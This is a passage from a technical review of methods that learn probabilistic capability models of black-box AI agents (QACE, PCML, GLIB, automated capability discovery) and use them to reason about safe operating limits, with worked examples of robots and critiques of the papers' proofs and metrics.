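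Verma and colleagues also ran a user study to test whether people can use the learned descriptions. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda game. One group then read English descriptions of the six learned capabilities, and the other read descriptions of the keystrokes.

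Participants first picked a short summary for each description, from eight options for the capabilities or five for the keystrokes. The rest of the survey used that summary as the name of the capability or key.

Then both groups answered the same five questions. Each question showed one picture of the game at the start and another at the end, and asked how Link could get from one to the other. Participants chose from five options, which were sequences of capabilities for one group and keystrokes for the other. A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. They report discarding 23 responses and analysing 43 from the capability group and 41 from the keystroke group, which leaves one person unaccounted for.

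The capability group was faster on average on all five questions, and each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). It also got more answers right, but Verma and colleagues report no significance test for accuracy.

Most participants in the capability group also picked the right summaries:

| Capability | Correct summary | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Go next to Ganon | 100% | |
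| Go next to the key | 100% | |
| Go next to the door | 91% | "Go next to wall" (9%) |
| Defeat Ganon | 100% | |
| Pick up the key | 84% | "Break key" (16%) |
| Open the door | 100% | |

The task was fairly easy because everyone had just read that Link must defeat Ganon and get the key. A user who meets an unfamiliar robot has no such description of what to expect.

The difference in speed is also unsurprising. In Verma and colleagues' example question, the keystroke options are a dozen or more keys long, so that group had to trace a path across the grid for each option. The capability group could skip this because the program plans the path itself. This is an advantage of describing an agent by its capabilities, but a hand-written list of six capability names, with no preconditions or effects, would have it too. A third group with only the names would have shown how much the learned conditions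 add. The study also didn't test whether people notice when a capability won't work, which is what preconditions are for.

### One language model testing another

iCaML can find only changes in a simulator that the user's vocabulary can describe. This leaves out most of what people do with a language model, such as asking it to explain a contract or write a story. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) looks for these open-ended capabilities. One language model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the same model.

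The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new type of task. It writes a short program with two examples, the instructions for the subject, and a scoring rule. If code can't check the answer, a language model judges it. The scientist can revise its proposal several times and make it harder or easier depending on how the subject does. A separate check compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. The subject tries each task five times and passes with a success rate of 60%.

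With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including logic puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. About 20% of proposals were still new at the end, so the search hadn't run out of new tasks. Each task cost about $0.10 to create. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the automatic judge was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

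One of the published failures depends on how the answer is scored. GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer began with "Dog", and Lu and colleagues present this as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a literal search for "dog" finds nothing to replace, and the answer is correct under that reading.

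The results also depend on which model acts as the scientist, much as iCaML's results depend on the choice of vocabulary and recordings. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Many of these tasks were more abstract, such as designing a language for a species that uses echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend combining several scientists.

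The final report describes the successes and failures in each group of tasks, but not preconditions or effects. A user can't tell from the solved riddle whether GPT-4o would manage 18 clues, or whether it needs the clues in a certain order. An iCaML-style assessor would vary these conditions one at a time, but it would need words for them in its vocabulary and an agent that gives the same answer every time. Lu and colleagues tested only written tasks with a single reply, so their experiments don't cover agents that act over many steps. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, which the next section covers, keeps the preconditions and effects and drops the requirement that the agent always behave the same way.

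## Assessing agents whose actions have random outcomes

The deterministic assessor discards a version of the model as soon as one answer contradicts it. If the agent's actions have random outcomes, a single unlucky trial can permanently eliminate the correct version. For example, the café robot's pick-item instruction changes nothing one time in ten, even when every precondition holds. Suppose the assessor is comparing a version in which the robot ends up holding the item with one in which it doesn't. If the robot does nothing, the assessor discards the first version, stores the answer and never asks the question again. Over ten trials, the chance that the robot does nothing at least once is 65%.

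More cautious elimination wouldn't solve this, because a deterministic model gives each action only one result, so none of the candidates is right. Verma and colleagues therefore changed the type of model as well as the queries in their 2023 method, Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE). They write the models in PPDDL, a version of PDDL in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a probability. The precondition of pick-item is still a plain list: the robot has a free arm and a charged battery and is at the item's location. Once it holds, exactly one of three outcomes occurs:

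| Probability | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | holding(item) becomes true; empty-arm and at(location, item) become false |
| 0.2 | has-charge becomes false |
| 0.1 | Nothing |

### Possible outcomes first, probabilities afterwards

A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many probabilistic models, and the assessor can't eliminate them one by one. QACE instead first learns each instruction's precondition and possible outcomes, ignoring the probabilities. It then estimates the probability of each outcome by counting how often it occurs.

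The first phase goes through the slots as the deterministic algorithm does, comparing versions with the slot set to true, false or absent, but the assessor treats results differently. One trial that ends with the robot holding the can shows that this outcome is possible. A trial in which nothing happens no longer contradicts that and only adds another outcome to the list. The assessor also adds any new outcome that occurs while it is testing another slot, so it can still record a result that it missed earlier.

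Planning researchers call the model at this stage *fully observable and non-deterministic*, or FOND. The FOND description of pick-item in the paper's appendix lists the pickup and the loss of charge but omits the third outcome, in which the robot tries and does nothing. The assessor should include this outcome, because a user whose model lacked it would have no explanation for that behavior.

The third outcome, a blank trial, would also look like an unmet precondition in Marpally's program for running queries, which counted an instruction as failed if the state stayed the same. If the simulator doesn't report whether the instruction ran, repeating the trial helps tell the two apart, because five blanks in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000 when the preconditions hold.

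### Policy simulation queries

A fixed sequence of instructions doesn't suit an agent like this. If the assessor tells the robot to pick up a can and then put it in the dishwasher, the second step makes no sense when the first has failed. QACE instead gives the robot a policy, which specifies an instruction for each situation that might arise. Verma and colleagues call this a *policy simulation query*, written ⟨s_I, π, G, α, η⟩:

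- s_I is the starting state, such as "the robot and the soda can are at table 1".
- π is the policy. If there is an item on the table and the arm is empty, the robot picks up the item. If it is holding an item and isn't at the dishwasher, it moves there.
- G is a condition that ends the run.
- α is the largest number of steps in one run.
- η is the number of runs.

The answer includes whether the agent reached G in *any* of the runs, which the assessor uses to compare versions of the model. It also includes the state before, the instruction and the state after for every step in every run, which the assessor later uses to estimate probabilities.

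The step limit is necessary because a policy can loop. If a robot fails to grip the can, its situation hasn't changed, so it tries again. In their experiments, Verma and colleagues set the limit, α, to twice the depth of the deepest policy, which allows some retries. They set η to 5.

Five runs are enough for some purposes. Suppose the assessor wants to test place-item and has to start with the can on the table. The policy has two steps, picking up the can and then placing it, and the limit is four. The robot gets up to three attempts at the pickup, unless it loses its charge first. It reaches the second step in about 78% of runs, and all five runs fail to reach it in only about one in 1,800 queries.

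Five runs, however, are too few to find rare outcomes reliably. They miss the loss of charge about a third of the time and the blank outcome 59% of the time, so the assessor relies on seeing pick-item again in other queries to find these outcomes.

### How a planner finds the policy

The assessor finds a distinguishing query much as before, by using a planner to run two versions of the model side by side until they diverge, but the planner now has to allow for every outcome. Verma and colleagues used one called PRP. Planners of this type distinguish three kinds of solution. A *weak* solution may reach the goal, while a *strong* one reaches it whatever happens. A *strong cyclic* solution reaches it as long as every possible outcome of an action eventually occurs if the action is repeated, so the agent can keep trying until the step works.

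A lemma in the paper, that the assessor's planning problem always has a strong solution, seems too optimistic. If the policy for testing place-item has to begin with pick-item, the robot may lose its charge and never hold the can. The proof considers only the last step of the policy. The lemma holds when a saved state already has the can in the robot's hand. In other cases, a weak solution is usually good enough in practice, since the robot has to reach the goal in only one of the five runs.

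If the robot can't carry out some step of the policy, the assessor can't eliminate either version and needs another starting state. The deterministic algorithm had no way to find one when an action couldn't run in any of its saved states. QACE partly solves this problem with *directed exploration*. Once the assessor knows the precondition and at least one effect of an instruction, it can use that instruction to move around the simulated world. It gives the instruction only when the precondition holds, so it doesn't waste trials on failures, and it saves the states it reaches. An assessor that had learned how the delivery robot drives could send a truck to the depot and find out that charge_truck works there.

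An instruction is harder to execute for the first time when its precondition is unknown. The assessor may have to try it with every combination of objects, and in the worst case must search at random, which can take time exponential in the size of the problem. Verma and colleagues report that in practice directed exploration found at least one state and choice of objects that worked.

### What precision costs

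In the second phase, QACE estimates the probability of an outcome by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of times the robot carried out the instruction. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the probability that makes the recorded results most likely.

The usual measure of its precision is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for an outcome with probability p after n observations. For pick-item's 0.7, this gives:

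| Observations | Standard error | Rough 95% range | Chance of never seeing a 1% outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.52 to 0.88 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.57 to 0.83 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.67 to 0.73 | Under 0.01% |

Halving the error takes four times as many observations. After 25 observations, the user can tell that the robot usually succeeds, but not whether it fails one time in eight or almost half the time.

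Verma and colleagues calculate that each instruction gets at least 2 × |P| × η observations, where |P| is the number of predicates and η is the number of runs per query. For pick-item, with five predicates and five runs per query, that minimum is 50. Fewer may be useful for estimating how often the instruction succeeds, because the assessor deliberately runs some of these queries with a precondition unmet. A trial with an empty battery confirms that pick-item needs charge, but it gives no information about how often a charged robot succeeds.

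The last column matters most to an owner who worries about rare accidents. If the robot smashes a plate one time in a hundred, 50 trials will probably not produce a smashed plate, and the model won't include that outcome. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one smashed plate, the assessor needs 299 trials.

People who test language-model agents have the same difficulty with tasks that an agent rarely completes. Phuong and colleagues proposed two shortcuts, one that splits a task into milestones and one that uses guidance from a human expert. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* compares both with plain repetition and finds that they reduce the variance of the estimates but introduce bias. Such bias could arise if an assessor estimated a robot's success rates at picking up a can and at carrying it, then multiplied them. If a poor grip makes the robot more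 likely to drop the can, and the assessor measured carrying only with well-gripped cans, the product will be too high however many trials the robot runs.

### What the guarantees require

Verma and colleagues prove two theorems about QACE. Both assume that the setting is fully observable and that PPDDL can correctly describe the agent using the available predicates.

The first theorem covers the model before the assessor adds probabilities. A transition is *possible* for the agent if its probability is greater than zero. The model is sound if it allows only possible transitions, and complete if it allows all of them. The theorem is that the model is sound if all the user's predicates belong to the true model's vocabulary, and also complete if the user has the whole vocabulary.

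With a reduced vocabulary, the soundness result guarantees only that the model contains no false entries. If the user has no word for has-charge, the model lacks that precondition and predicts that a robot with a flat battery can pick things up. The completeness proof covers only outcomes that appear in at least one run, so a model learned from a finite number of runs is complete only if every outcome happened to occur.

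The second theorem is that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of runs per query grows without limit. This holds if the model from the first phase is sound and complete, the trials are independent, and the outcomes are *identifiable*, meaning that some state exists from which each outcome leads to a visibly different result.

Pick-item meets this condition because holding the can, losing charge and changing nothing all look different. But suppose a robot sometimes spills a drink, and the vocabulary has a word for a clean table. The assessor can tell a spill from a trial in which nothing happened if the table starts clean, but the two look the same if it is already dirty.

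The proof for QACE counts only trials from states where the outcomes can be told apart, but the algorithm as stated in the paper divides by all the times the robot carried out the instruction. If the robot spills 20% of the time and half the trials start with a table already dirty, so that a new spill can't be detected, the algorithm's rule would give 10%. Anyone who implements QACE should use the proof's counting rule.

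### Five agents and a comparison with GLIB

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents:

| Agent | What it does | Predicates | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café robot | Serves food and clears tables | 5 | 4 |
| Warehouse robot | Stacks boxes, and may destroy delicate ones | 8 | 4 |
| Driving agent | Drives between places, and may get a flat tire | 4 | 2 |
| First responder | Drives to emergencies and treats victims | 13 | 10 |
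| Elevator controller | Runs several elevators in one building | 12 | 10 |

The café robot was the most realistic agent, since its software computes the arm movements for each instruction at run time. The other four come from standard problems in probabilistic planning. For each agent, the assessor learned a model from one problem with at most seven objects. The researchers then tested the model on problems with twice as many objects.

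They compared QACE with GLIB, an exploration method that generates new goals. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020) designed GLIB for an agent that explores its own world, but an outside assessor can choose the goals instead. Each goal is paired with an action to try once the goal is reached. In a world of keys and doors, GLIB might pair the goal "be where a key is" with the action "pick up the key".

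Chitnis and colleagues argue that planning with a model that is still wrong is less risky than it sounds, because a plan that fails exposes an error in the model. If the faulty model makes every goal look impossible, GLIB's fallback to random actions helps. Under some assumptions about the planner, the learner and the world, they prove that the learned model converges to the true one with probability 1.

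GLIB has two versions. GLIB-G chooses goals about particular objects, such as "the robot is at table 3", while GLIB-L chooses goals about objects in general, such as "the robot is at some table with a can on it".

The comparison covered four agents, because the café robot's software didn't work with GLIB. Verma and colleagues ran each method 30 times per agent, with a four-hour limit. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as GLIB-G to reach the error level at which GLIB-G stopped improving. It also finished much sooner on three of the four agents. GLIB-L spent so long choosing goals that it took very few actions before time ran out. GLIB-G acted often, but once it had learned something wrong, it tended to generate the same plan repeatedly. These results don't contradict the convergence proof, which sets no time limit.

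GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot. Verma and colleagues explain that this robot has just two instructions, one of them deterministic, so a few observations are enough. But their list gives the warehouse robot four instructions. They may have described the driving agent by mistake, since it has two instructions, to drive and to change a tire, and changing a tire always works.

Some of QACE's advantage may come from its access to the simulator. QACE can start a query from any state it chooses, whereas GLIB, as Chitnis and colleagues describe it, starts each episode from a randomly drawn initial state and can reach other states only by acting. The rest presumably comes from how QACE chooses its tests. *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* (2025), which builds on GLIB, describes an idealised explorer called Oracle-BFS that has access to the true model and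 searches for situations in which the learned model is wrong. QACE, like any real assessor, lacks the true model, and it searches instead for situations in which two candidate models disagree, where at least one of them must be wrong.

### Two ways to measure the error

The paper has two measures of a learned model's error. Both use test transitions recorded from the true agent, each consisting of a state, an instruction and the next state.

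The first is the *variational distance*, the average absolute difference between the probabilities that the true model and the learned model assign to the next state in each test transition. A perfect model scores 0, and QACE's models scored approximately 0 for all five agents.

This measure doesn't work for GLIB, which learns a set of rules for each instruction instead of a single description, so Verma and colleagues used an approximate measure for the comparison. They drew 3,500 test transitions, randomly sampled one next state from each learned model for every transition, and counted how often the sampled state differed from the recorded one.

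When outcomes are random, even a perfect model often fails this test. Suppose the learned description of pick-item is exactly right. The recorded outcome and the outcome sampled from the model match if both are pickups (0.7 × 0.7), both are losses of charge (0.2 × 0.2) or both are blanks (0.1 × 0.1). The probability of a match is therefore 0.54, and the perfect model scores 0.46, the probability of a mismatch.

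A wrong model can do better. The table compares three models of pick-item, assuming that the test transitions contain the outcomes in their true proportions:

| Learned probabilities (pickup, charge lost, no change) | Variational distance | Sampled measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (correct) | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The model in the last row predicts that the robot always succeeds. It is the worst of the three by the first measure but the best by the second, because always predicting the most common outcome produces many correct guesses. A narrow lead on the sampled measure, such as GLIB's with the warehouse robot, is therefore weak evidence that a model is closer to the truth.

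The variational distance can also be close to 0 when a model omits a rare outcome, such as an accident. If a model leaves out an outcome that happens 1% of the time and adds that 1% to the probability of the pickup, its distance is only about 0.007.

### When there is no list of instructions

QACE needs a list of the names of the agent's instructions. A robot controlled by a language model has no such list, because people can ask it for anything. In *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023) took a step towards assessing such agents. Their method discovers capabilities from initial observations, then uses queries to learn their probabilities. Bramblett and colleagues went further in December 2025 with a method they tested on agents built on foundation models. A co-author's website still listed the paper as a preprint in June 2026.

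Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML) identifies each capability by an *intent*, a condition the agent tries to make true, such as "room l1 is clean". The assessor finds candidate intents by watching what changes during a random walk in the simulator, then extends them to other objects of the same type. To test an intent, the assessor tells the agent to achieve it and records the state the agent ends up in.

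The models are more flexible than QACE's. A capability can have several conditions, each with its own outcomes and probabilities, and a condition can contain "or". Bramblett and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner:

```
Intent:     clean(l1)
Condition:  has(robot, vacuum) and
            (charged(robot) or at(charger, robot))
Outcomes:   0.50  clean(l1), not charged(robot)
            0.25  clean(l1), at(charger, robot)
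            0.25  not charged(robot)
```

Under this condition, the robot cleans the room three times out of four. The earlier methods could handle the "or" only if the user added a predicate such as "the robot has access to power".

PCML also requires less of the simulator. The simulator must be able to reset the world and return to states that have already occurred, but it doesn't have to accept states that the assessor has edited. The assessor therefore avoids the problem of invalid states, but can test only situations that the agent or the simulator has reached.

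### An optimistic and a pessimistic model

PCML keeps all its observations instead of filling in slots, and builds two models from them. The models differ in how they treat states that the assessor hasn't tried.

For each capability, the assessor first groups the states in which it has seen the same set of outcomes. Suppose the vacuum robot's state depends on whether it has the vacuum, whether it is charged, and whether it is at the charger, which gives eight possible states. The assessor has tried two of them, both with a charged robot away from the charger. The robot cleaned the room when it had the vacuum, and nothing happened when it didn't.

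The *pessimistic* model makes predictions only for these two states. The *optimistic* model also applies each group's outcomes to every state that the assessor hasn't seen in another group, so it allows the robot either to clean the room or to do nothing in the six untried states. The models disagree about all six, so these are the states to try next. Each new observation reduces the disagreement between the models.

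The drawback of the pessimistic model, which PCML returns, is that it never generalises. Even if the observations include the robot cleaning the room in one state, the model makes no prediction for a state that differs in a single irrelevant detail. Each extra true-or-false statement can double the number of states, so 20 statements allow more than a million, although many may be impossible. PCML does not assume that conditions are plain lists, so it needs more observations than the deterministic algorithm, which makes that assumption and needs only a few queries per slot.

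### Using tree search to create test tasks

The assessor now needs a policy that leads the agent to a situation where the two models disagree. PCML looks for one by predicting the results of a series of capabilities under both models. Because outcomes are random, each model predicts a probability distribution over possible states. The search favors policies that make the two distributions differ more.

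There are too many policies to try them all, so PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became well known through programs for the board game Go. It simulates many imagined runs and concentrates on the promising ones. At each state s, it chooses the capability c with the highest value of

    Q(s, c) + κ √( ln N(s) / N(s, c) )

Q(s, c) estimates how much disagreement follows from choosing c in s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(s, c) is the number of times it has chosen c there. The second term is large for capabilities the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too soon on one with a high early estimate. Bramblett and colleagues set κ to √2 and ran 1,000 iterations per query.

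The method has two versions, PCML-E and PCML-S. PCML-E tracks the exact probability of every predicted state. It measures disagreement by the total variation distance, which is 0 if the models make identical predictions and 1 if they have no predicted state in common. PCML-S reduces computation by following one sampled state at a time. It gives a reward when it reaches a state that is possible under only one model, because an agent that ends up there has refuted the other model.

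The agent then carries out the policy 25 times from the same start. The next query usually begins from one of the states where these runs ended, and the assessor favors states it has seen less often. If the search finds no useful policy, the assessor uses a random one. The assessor stops when time runs out or when 20 queries in a row have produced nothing new.

This search can find tests that need several preparatory steps, which a strategy that scores one step at a time would miss. In the first-responder problem, some transitions are reachable only through particular sequences of capabilities. Unlike random exploration, PCML consistently found these sequences.

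### What it means when the two models agree

Bramblett and colleagues prove five theorems. The first concerns the data collected so far. The pessimistic model allows exactly the transitions that the assessor has observed, and the optimistic model allows all of those and possibly more. (The theorem as printed calls the optimistic model "sound", but the proof shows that it is complete, and a model that makes guesses about untried states can't be sound in this sense.)

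The other results assume that the user's vocabulary can express the agent's true capabilities. Under this assumption, some finite set of further observations would make the two models agree. If every possible outcome has also been observed in every state, models that agree are correct. With unlimited samples, the variational distance from the true model falls to zero.

The condition about outcomes is essential because agreement between the models shows that the assessor has tried every state, but not that it has seen everything that can happen there. Both models come from the same observations, so if the vacuum robot knocks over a vase one time in a hundred and hasn't done so yet, both models omit that outcome and still agree. Even after 25 runs from one state, the assessor will more likely than not have never seen the robot knock over the vase.

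The last theorem omits this condition. According to the theorem as written, once the two models agree, they and every other model that fits the observations are correct. Its proof assumes that the assessor has already observed every possible transition, so it doesn't support this stronger statement.

### What the foundation-model agents could do

Three of the test agents used foundation models. The MiniGrid agent used GPT-4.1-mini to move through a small grid with locked doors, a key and lava. The SayCan agent used Llama-3.1-8B to choose skills for a simulated robot arm with four blocks and a cup. The third agent used Phi-4-multimodal to pick from a list of legal moves, given pictures of three blocks. The other agents were a trained agent in the cooking game Overcooked and a conventional planner, LAO\*, working on standard planning problems.

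The learned models exposed some odd behaviour:

| Agent | Capability | What PCML found |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Go to the north-west | Works 10% of the time; the agent also takes a key and opens a door that it doesn't need |
| MiniGrid | Get the blue key in the south-west | Works 80% of the time from the north-west, but fails when the agent starts near the key |
| SayCan | Put the green block on the yellow one | Works about 6% of the time; 40% of the time the arm picks up the whole tower |
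| LAO\* | Place block A | Always uses block C if it is clear, otherwise block B |

A benchmark score would not show the result in the second row. An owner who knows about it can start the agent on the other side of the grid. The models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates don't indicate how well newer foundation models would do.

The SayCan agent's 6% in the third row may also depend on how far apart the blocks are. Bramblett and colleagues trace many of the agent's failures to its object detector, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when they are close together. If the vocabulary has no word for the distance between blocks, the model averages over the distances that occurred during the assessment, and someone who always spreads the blocks out could see a very different rate.

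To measure accuracy, the researchers ran 1,000 new sequences of 10 to 30 capabilities and compared how often each transition occurred in these runs and in runs generated from the learned model. Comparing frequencies avoids the flaw in QACE's sampled measure. With enough trials, a perfect model of pick-item would score close to 0 instead of 0.46.

PCML-S had about 60% less error than random exploration on MiniGrid and about 20% less on SayCan, where the agent's behaviour was so erratic that each query gave the assessor less information. PCML-E had 60% less error on Overcooked. On a version of Blocksworld with random outcomes, random exploration needed 19 times as many trials to match PCML. With the Phi-4 agent and an elevator problem, PCML was ahead early on and then levelled off.

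These results compare PCML only with random exploration, so they don't show whether it is better than QACE or GLIB on the agents that all three could handle. The scores also leave out the agents' consistent failures, which a user would want described accurately too. Before the evaluation, Bramblett and colleagues removed every rule in which the agent failed to achieve its intent, and every capability that it never achieved.

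PCML's models refer to particular objects and places, so, unlike QACE's, they don't carry over to a larger building. Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalise them, but the results were inaccurate because the agents didn't behave uniformly. The MiniGrid agent, for example, could fetch the key from some parts of the grid but not from others with the same connections.

PCML's models also don't distinguish an agent's preferences from real inabilities, because PCML records what the agent does. The LAO\* agent could place block A on B when C is clear, but it has several equally good options, and its software always breaks the tie the same way. Bramblett and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

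## Reading safe operating limits from the model

Verma and Srivastava want their assessor to help people understand "the limits of an AI system's safe operability". Their group's experiments measured how accurate the learned models are and, in one user study, how well people can plan with them. To derive a safe operating limit from a model, the user also has to specify which results are unacceptable, because no query can reveal that.

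### Turning the model into sentences

Verma and colleagues suggest a simple template: in situations where the preconditions hold, carrying out the actions leads to the effects. For load_truck, this becomes "If the truck and the package are both at the location and the robot loads the package, the package will be in the truck and no longer at the location."

The template skips everything that isn't in the model, and some of that matters for safety. Suppose the owner adds a hazard predicate, toxic(?p), for packages that contain pesticide. In the earlier example, the robot loaded an ordinary package from the working state. The assessor needs one more query, with a toxic package in the same position. The robot loads it, and the package is still toxic afterwards, so "toxic" appears in neither the precondition nor the effect.

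The description of load_truck therefore doesn't change, so the template produces the same sentence as before, and an owner who reads it learns nothing about pesticide. It would help to add a sentence for every hazard predicate, even one absent from the description, such as "The robot loads the package whether or not it is toxic." If the precondition had included (not (toxic ?p)), the owner could rely on the robot to leave pesticide behind. Without that condition, the owner has to keep the robot from loading pesticide.

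### Searching for a way to reach a hazard

The owner doesn't mind pesticide in a truck, as long as no other goods share the truck with it. No single instruction is dangerous in itself, so reading the descriptions one by one won't reveal the problem. A planner can look for a combination that does. Planners usually search for a way to reach something the user wants, but here the goal describes the state to avoid:

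```
(:goal (exists (?t ?p ?q)
         (and (in ?p ?t) (in ?q ?t)
              (toxic ?p) (not (toxic ?q)))))
```

In words, some truck contains both a toxic package and a non-toxic one. Let p1 be groceries and p2 pesticide. The answer depends on where everything starts and which instructions the owner permits:

| Start | Permitted instructions | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| t1, p1 and p2 at l1 | load_truck | Hazard in two steps: load p1, load p2 |
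| t1 and p1 at l1, p2 at l2 | load_truck | No plan |
| t1 and p1 at l1, p2 at l2 | load_truck, drive_truck | Hazard in three steps: load p1, drive to l2, load p2 |
| t1, t2, p1 and p2 at l1 | load_truck, but p1 only into t1 and p2 only into t2 | No plan |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the truck is allowed to drive. A search that leaves out an instruction the owner will use can miss the hazard.

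The last row gives the owner a usable limit. With two trucks and no rule, each package can end up at l1, in t1 or in t2, so nine states are reachable, two of them hazardous. With the rule, only four states are reachable, and none are hazardous. Letting the robot drive and unload as well wouldn't make any hazardous state reachable, because load_truck is the only instruction that puts a package into a truck.

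### What it means when the planner finds nothing

If the planner finds a plan, the owner can run it in the simulator. Either the robot reaches the hazard, or the run exposes an error in the model. A "no plan" answer is harder to check because it covers instruction sequences of every length.

A planner's answer that the robot cannot reach a hazard is reliable only if the planner ruled out every possible plan, rather than running out of time. The model must also include everything the robot can do, because a single false precondition, such as "the package must be brown", could hide a route to the hazard. The search covers only hazards that the model's vocabulary can express.

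A few dozen queries are weak evidence that a learned model is complete. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that black-box testing can't, in general, certify that a system follows a rule in every case, because all its errors may fall in a few cases that nobody tests. With 20 true-or-false statements, a robot can be in about a million possible states. If it misbehaves in just one of them, 1,000 different random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

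The assessor avoids this problem only by assuming that the robot has a simple structure, in which every precondition is a plain list of conditions. No single state can then be an exception, so a few well-chosen queries determine how the robot behaves in all the others. The hazard search relies on the same assumption, which may well be false for a robot that runs on a neural network.

### Five pickups in a row

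The café robot's owner needs to know how likely the robot is to be stranded, not just whether it can be. The robot may lose its charge whenever it tries pick-item, so a search for *any* way to strand it will always find one.

In the model of Verma and colleagues, pick-item leads to a pickup (0.7), a loss of charge (0.2) or no change (0.1). Suppose the robot tries again whenever nothing changed and stops when it loses its charge. Let x be the probability that it eventually gets the item. It either succeeds on the first attempt or, one time in ten, ends up back where it started:

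    x = 0.7 + 0.1x
    x = 0.7 / 0.9 = 7/9 ≈ 0.78

The probability that the robot ends up stranded is 0.2/0.9 = 2/9, or about 0.22. This assumes that the preconditions hold at the start, that the robot can retry without limit, and that the three probabilities are exact and stay the same on every attempt.

The probability that five such pickups all succeed is (7/9)⁵, or about 28%, so the robot gets stranded in the other 72% of cases. An owner who accepts at most a 25% chance of this can leave the robot alone for one pickup but not for two, because the risk for two is 40%.

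The 28% figure also assumes that the robot always puts items down and moves between locations successfully, without losing its charge. It has only one arm, so it must put each item down before picking up the next. If placing an item were as risky as picking one up, the chance of completing five pickups and the four placements between them would be about 10%. If the robot weren't allowed to retry, the five pickups alone would succeed 17% of the time.

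The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of taking the robot from "charged" to "not charged", the only two battery states in the vocabulary. If a real battery runs down gradually, the first pickup would be safer than the model predicts and the fifth would be riskier.

Finally, the assessor only estimates the probabilities, by counting outcomes. After 50 attempts with every precondition met, the rough 95% range for the success rate of a single pickup with retries is 66% to 90%. The chance that five pickups all succeed is the fifth power of that rate, so its range is 12% to 59%, which is too wide to be of much use. After 1,000 attempts, the range for five pickups narrows to 24% to 34%.

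This kind of estimate doesn't need the assumption about simple structure, as long as the test situations are a random sample of those in which the owner will use the robot. But a sample from one café may not represent another. Wu and colleagues show that if the environments have nothing in common, the number of trials needed to estimate performance in all of them grows in proportion to the number of environments.

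### Can, acceptable and will

It is easy to read more into a model than it contains. Here are three claims about the robot with the groceries and the pesticide:

| Claim | Does the learned model support it? |
|---|---|
| The robot *can* load both packages into t1 | Yes, if the model is correct |
| The result is *acceptable* | Only together with the owner's rule about pesticide |
| The robot *will* load both into t1 when it plans for itself | No |

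The assessor tests the first claim. That claim is somewhat weaker for capabilities larger than single actions, because Verma and colleagues guarantee only that some sequence of primitive actions leads to the result. For the second claim, the model predicts the resulting state, and the owner has to judge that state. For example, even a perfectly accurate model of load_truck doesn't indicate that pesticide and groceries shouldn't travel together.

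The third claim depends on how the robot chooses its actions, and the basic method doesn't test this because the assessor writes the plans. Suppose t1 and t2 are both at l1, and the owner just tells the robot to get both packages into trucks. Eight two-step plans achieve this, because there are four ways to assign the packages to trucks and two orders in which to load them. Four of the eight put both packages in the same truck. All eight are the same length, so the model gives no reason to expect one over another. If the robot's software breaks ties by taking the first truck on its list, the robot will create the hazard every time.

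PCML gives some evidence about the third claim, as it did with the planner that always broke ties the same way, but only for the goals and starting states the assessor tried.

A reliable "no plan" answer is very valuable for an agent that makes its own decisions, because if the robot can't reach a hazard, it won't, however it plans. To get such an answer, the owner has to build the rule about trucks into the robot's software rather than just follow it when giving instructions.

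### What counts as a capability?

AI evaluators use "capability" in several ways. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) use it to cover what a system can and cannot do. They ask evaluators to specify the system tested, its version and the operating context. For the café robot, "can pick up items" would become a claim about one version of the software, in one simulator, with certain items.

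Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a test score is always an inference about capability, never a direct measurement, and that it depends on a theory of what being capable means, which evaluators rarely state. Most benchmarks take an average, which treats every question as equally informative. Jo and Wilson borrow several alternatives from educational testing, including the cognitive diagnostic model. In one version, a person who has all the skills a question requires will answer it correctly, apart from a small "slip" probability, and a person who lacks at least one of them can answer correctly only by a "guess".

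The model of pick-item has almost the same form, with conditions in place of skills. When all the conditions hold, an attempt "slips" with probability 0.3, and when any condition doesn't hold, the chance of a lucky guess is zero. So a learned planning model contains an explicit theory of capability, which may be wrong for a particular agent.

On another account, which has a long history in the philosophy of human abilities, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Some philosophers have adapted this account to language models without claiming that the models have intentions. They say a model is "trying" to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of its output. One test is whether the answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes.

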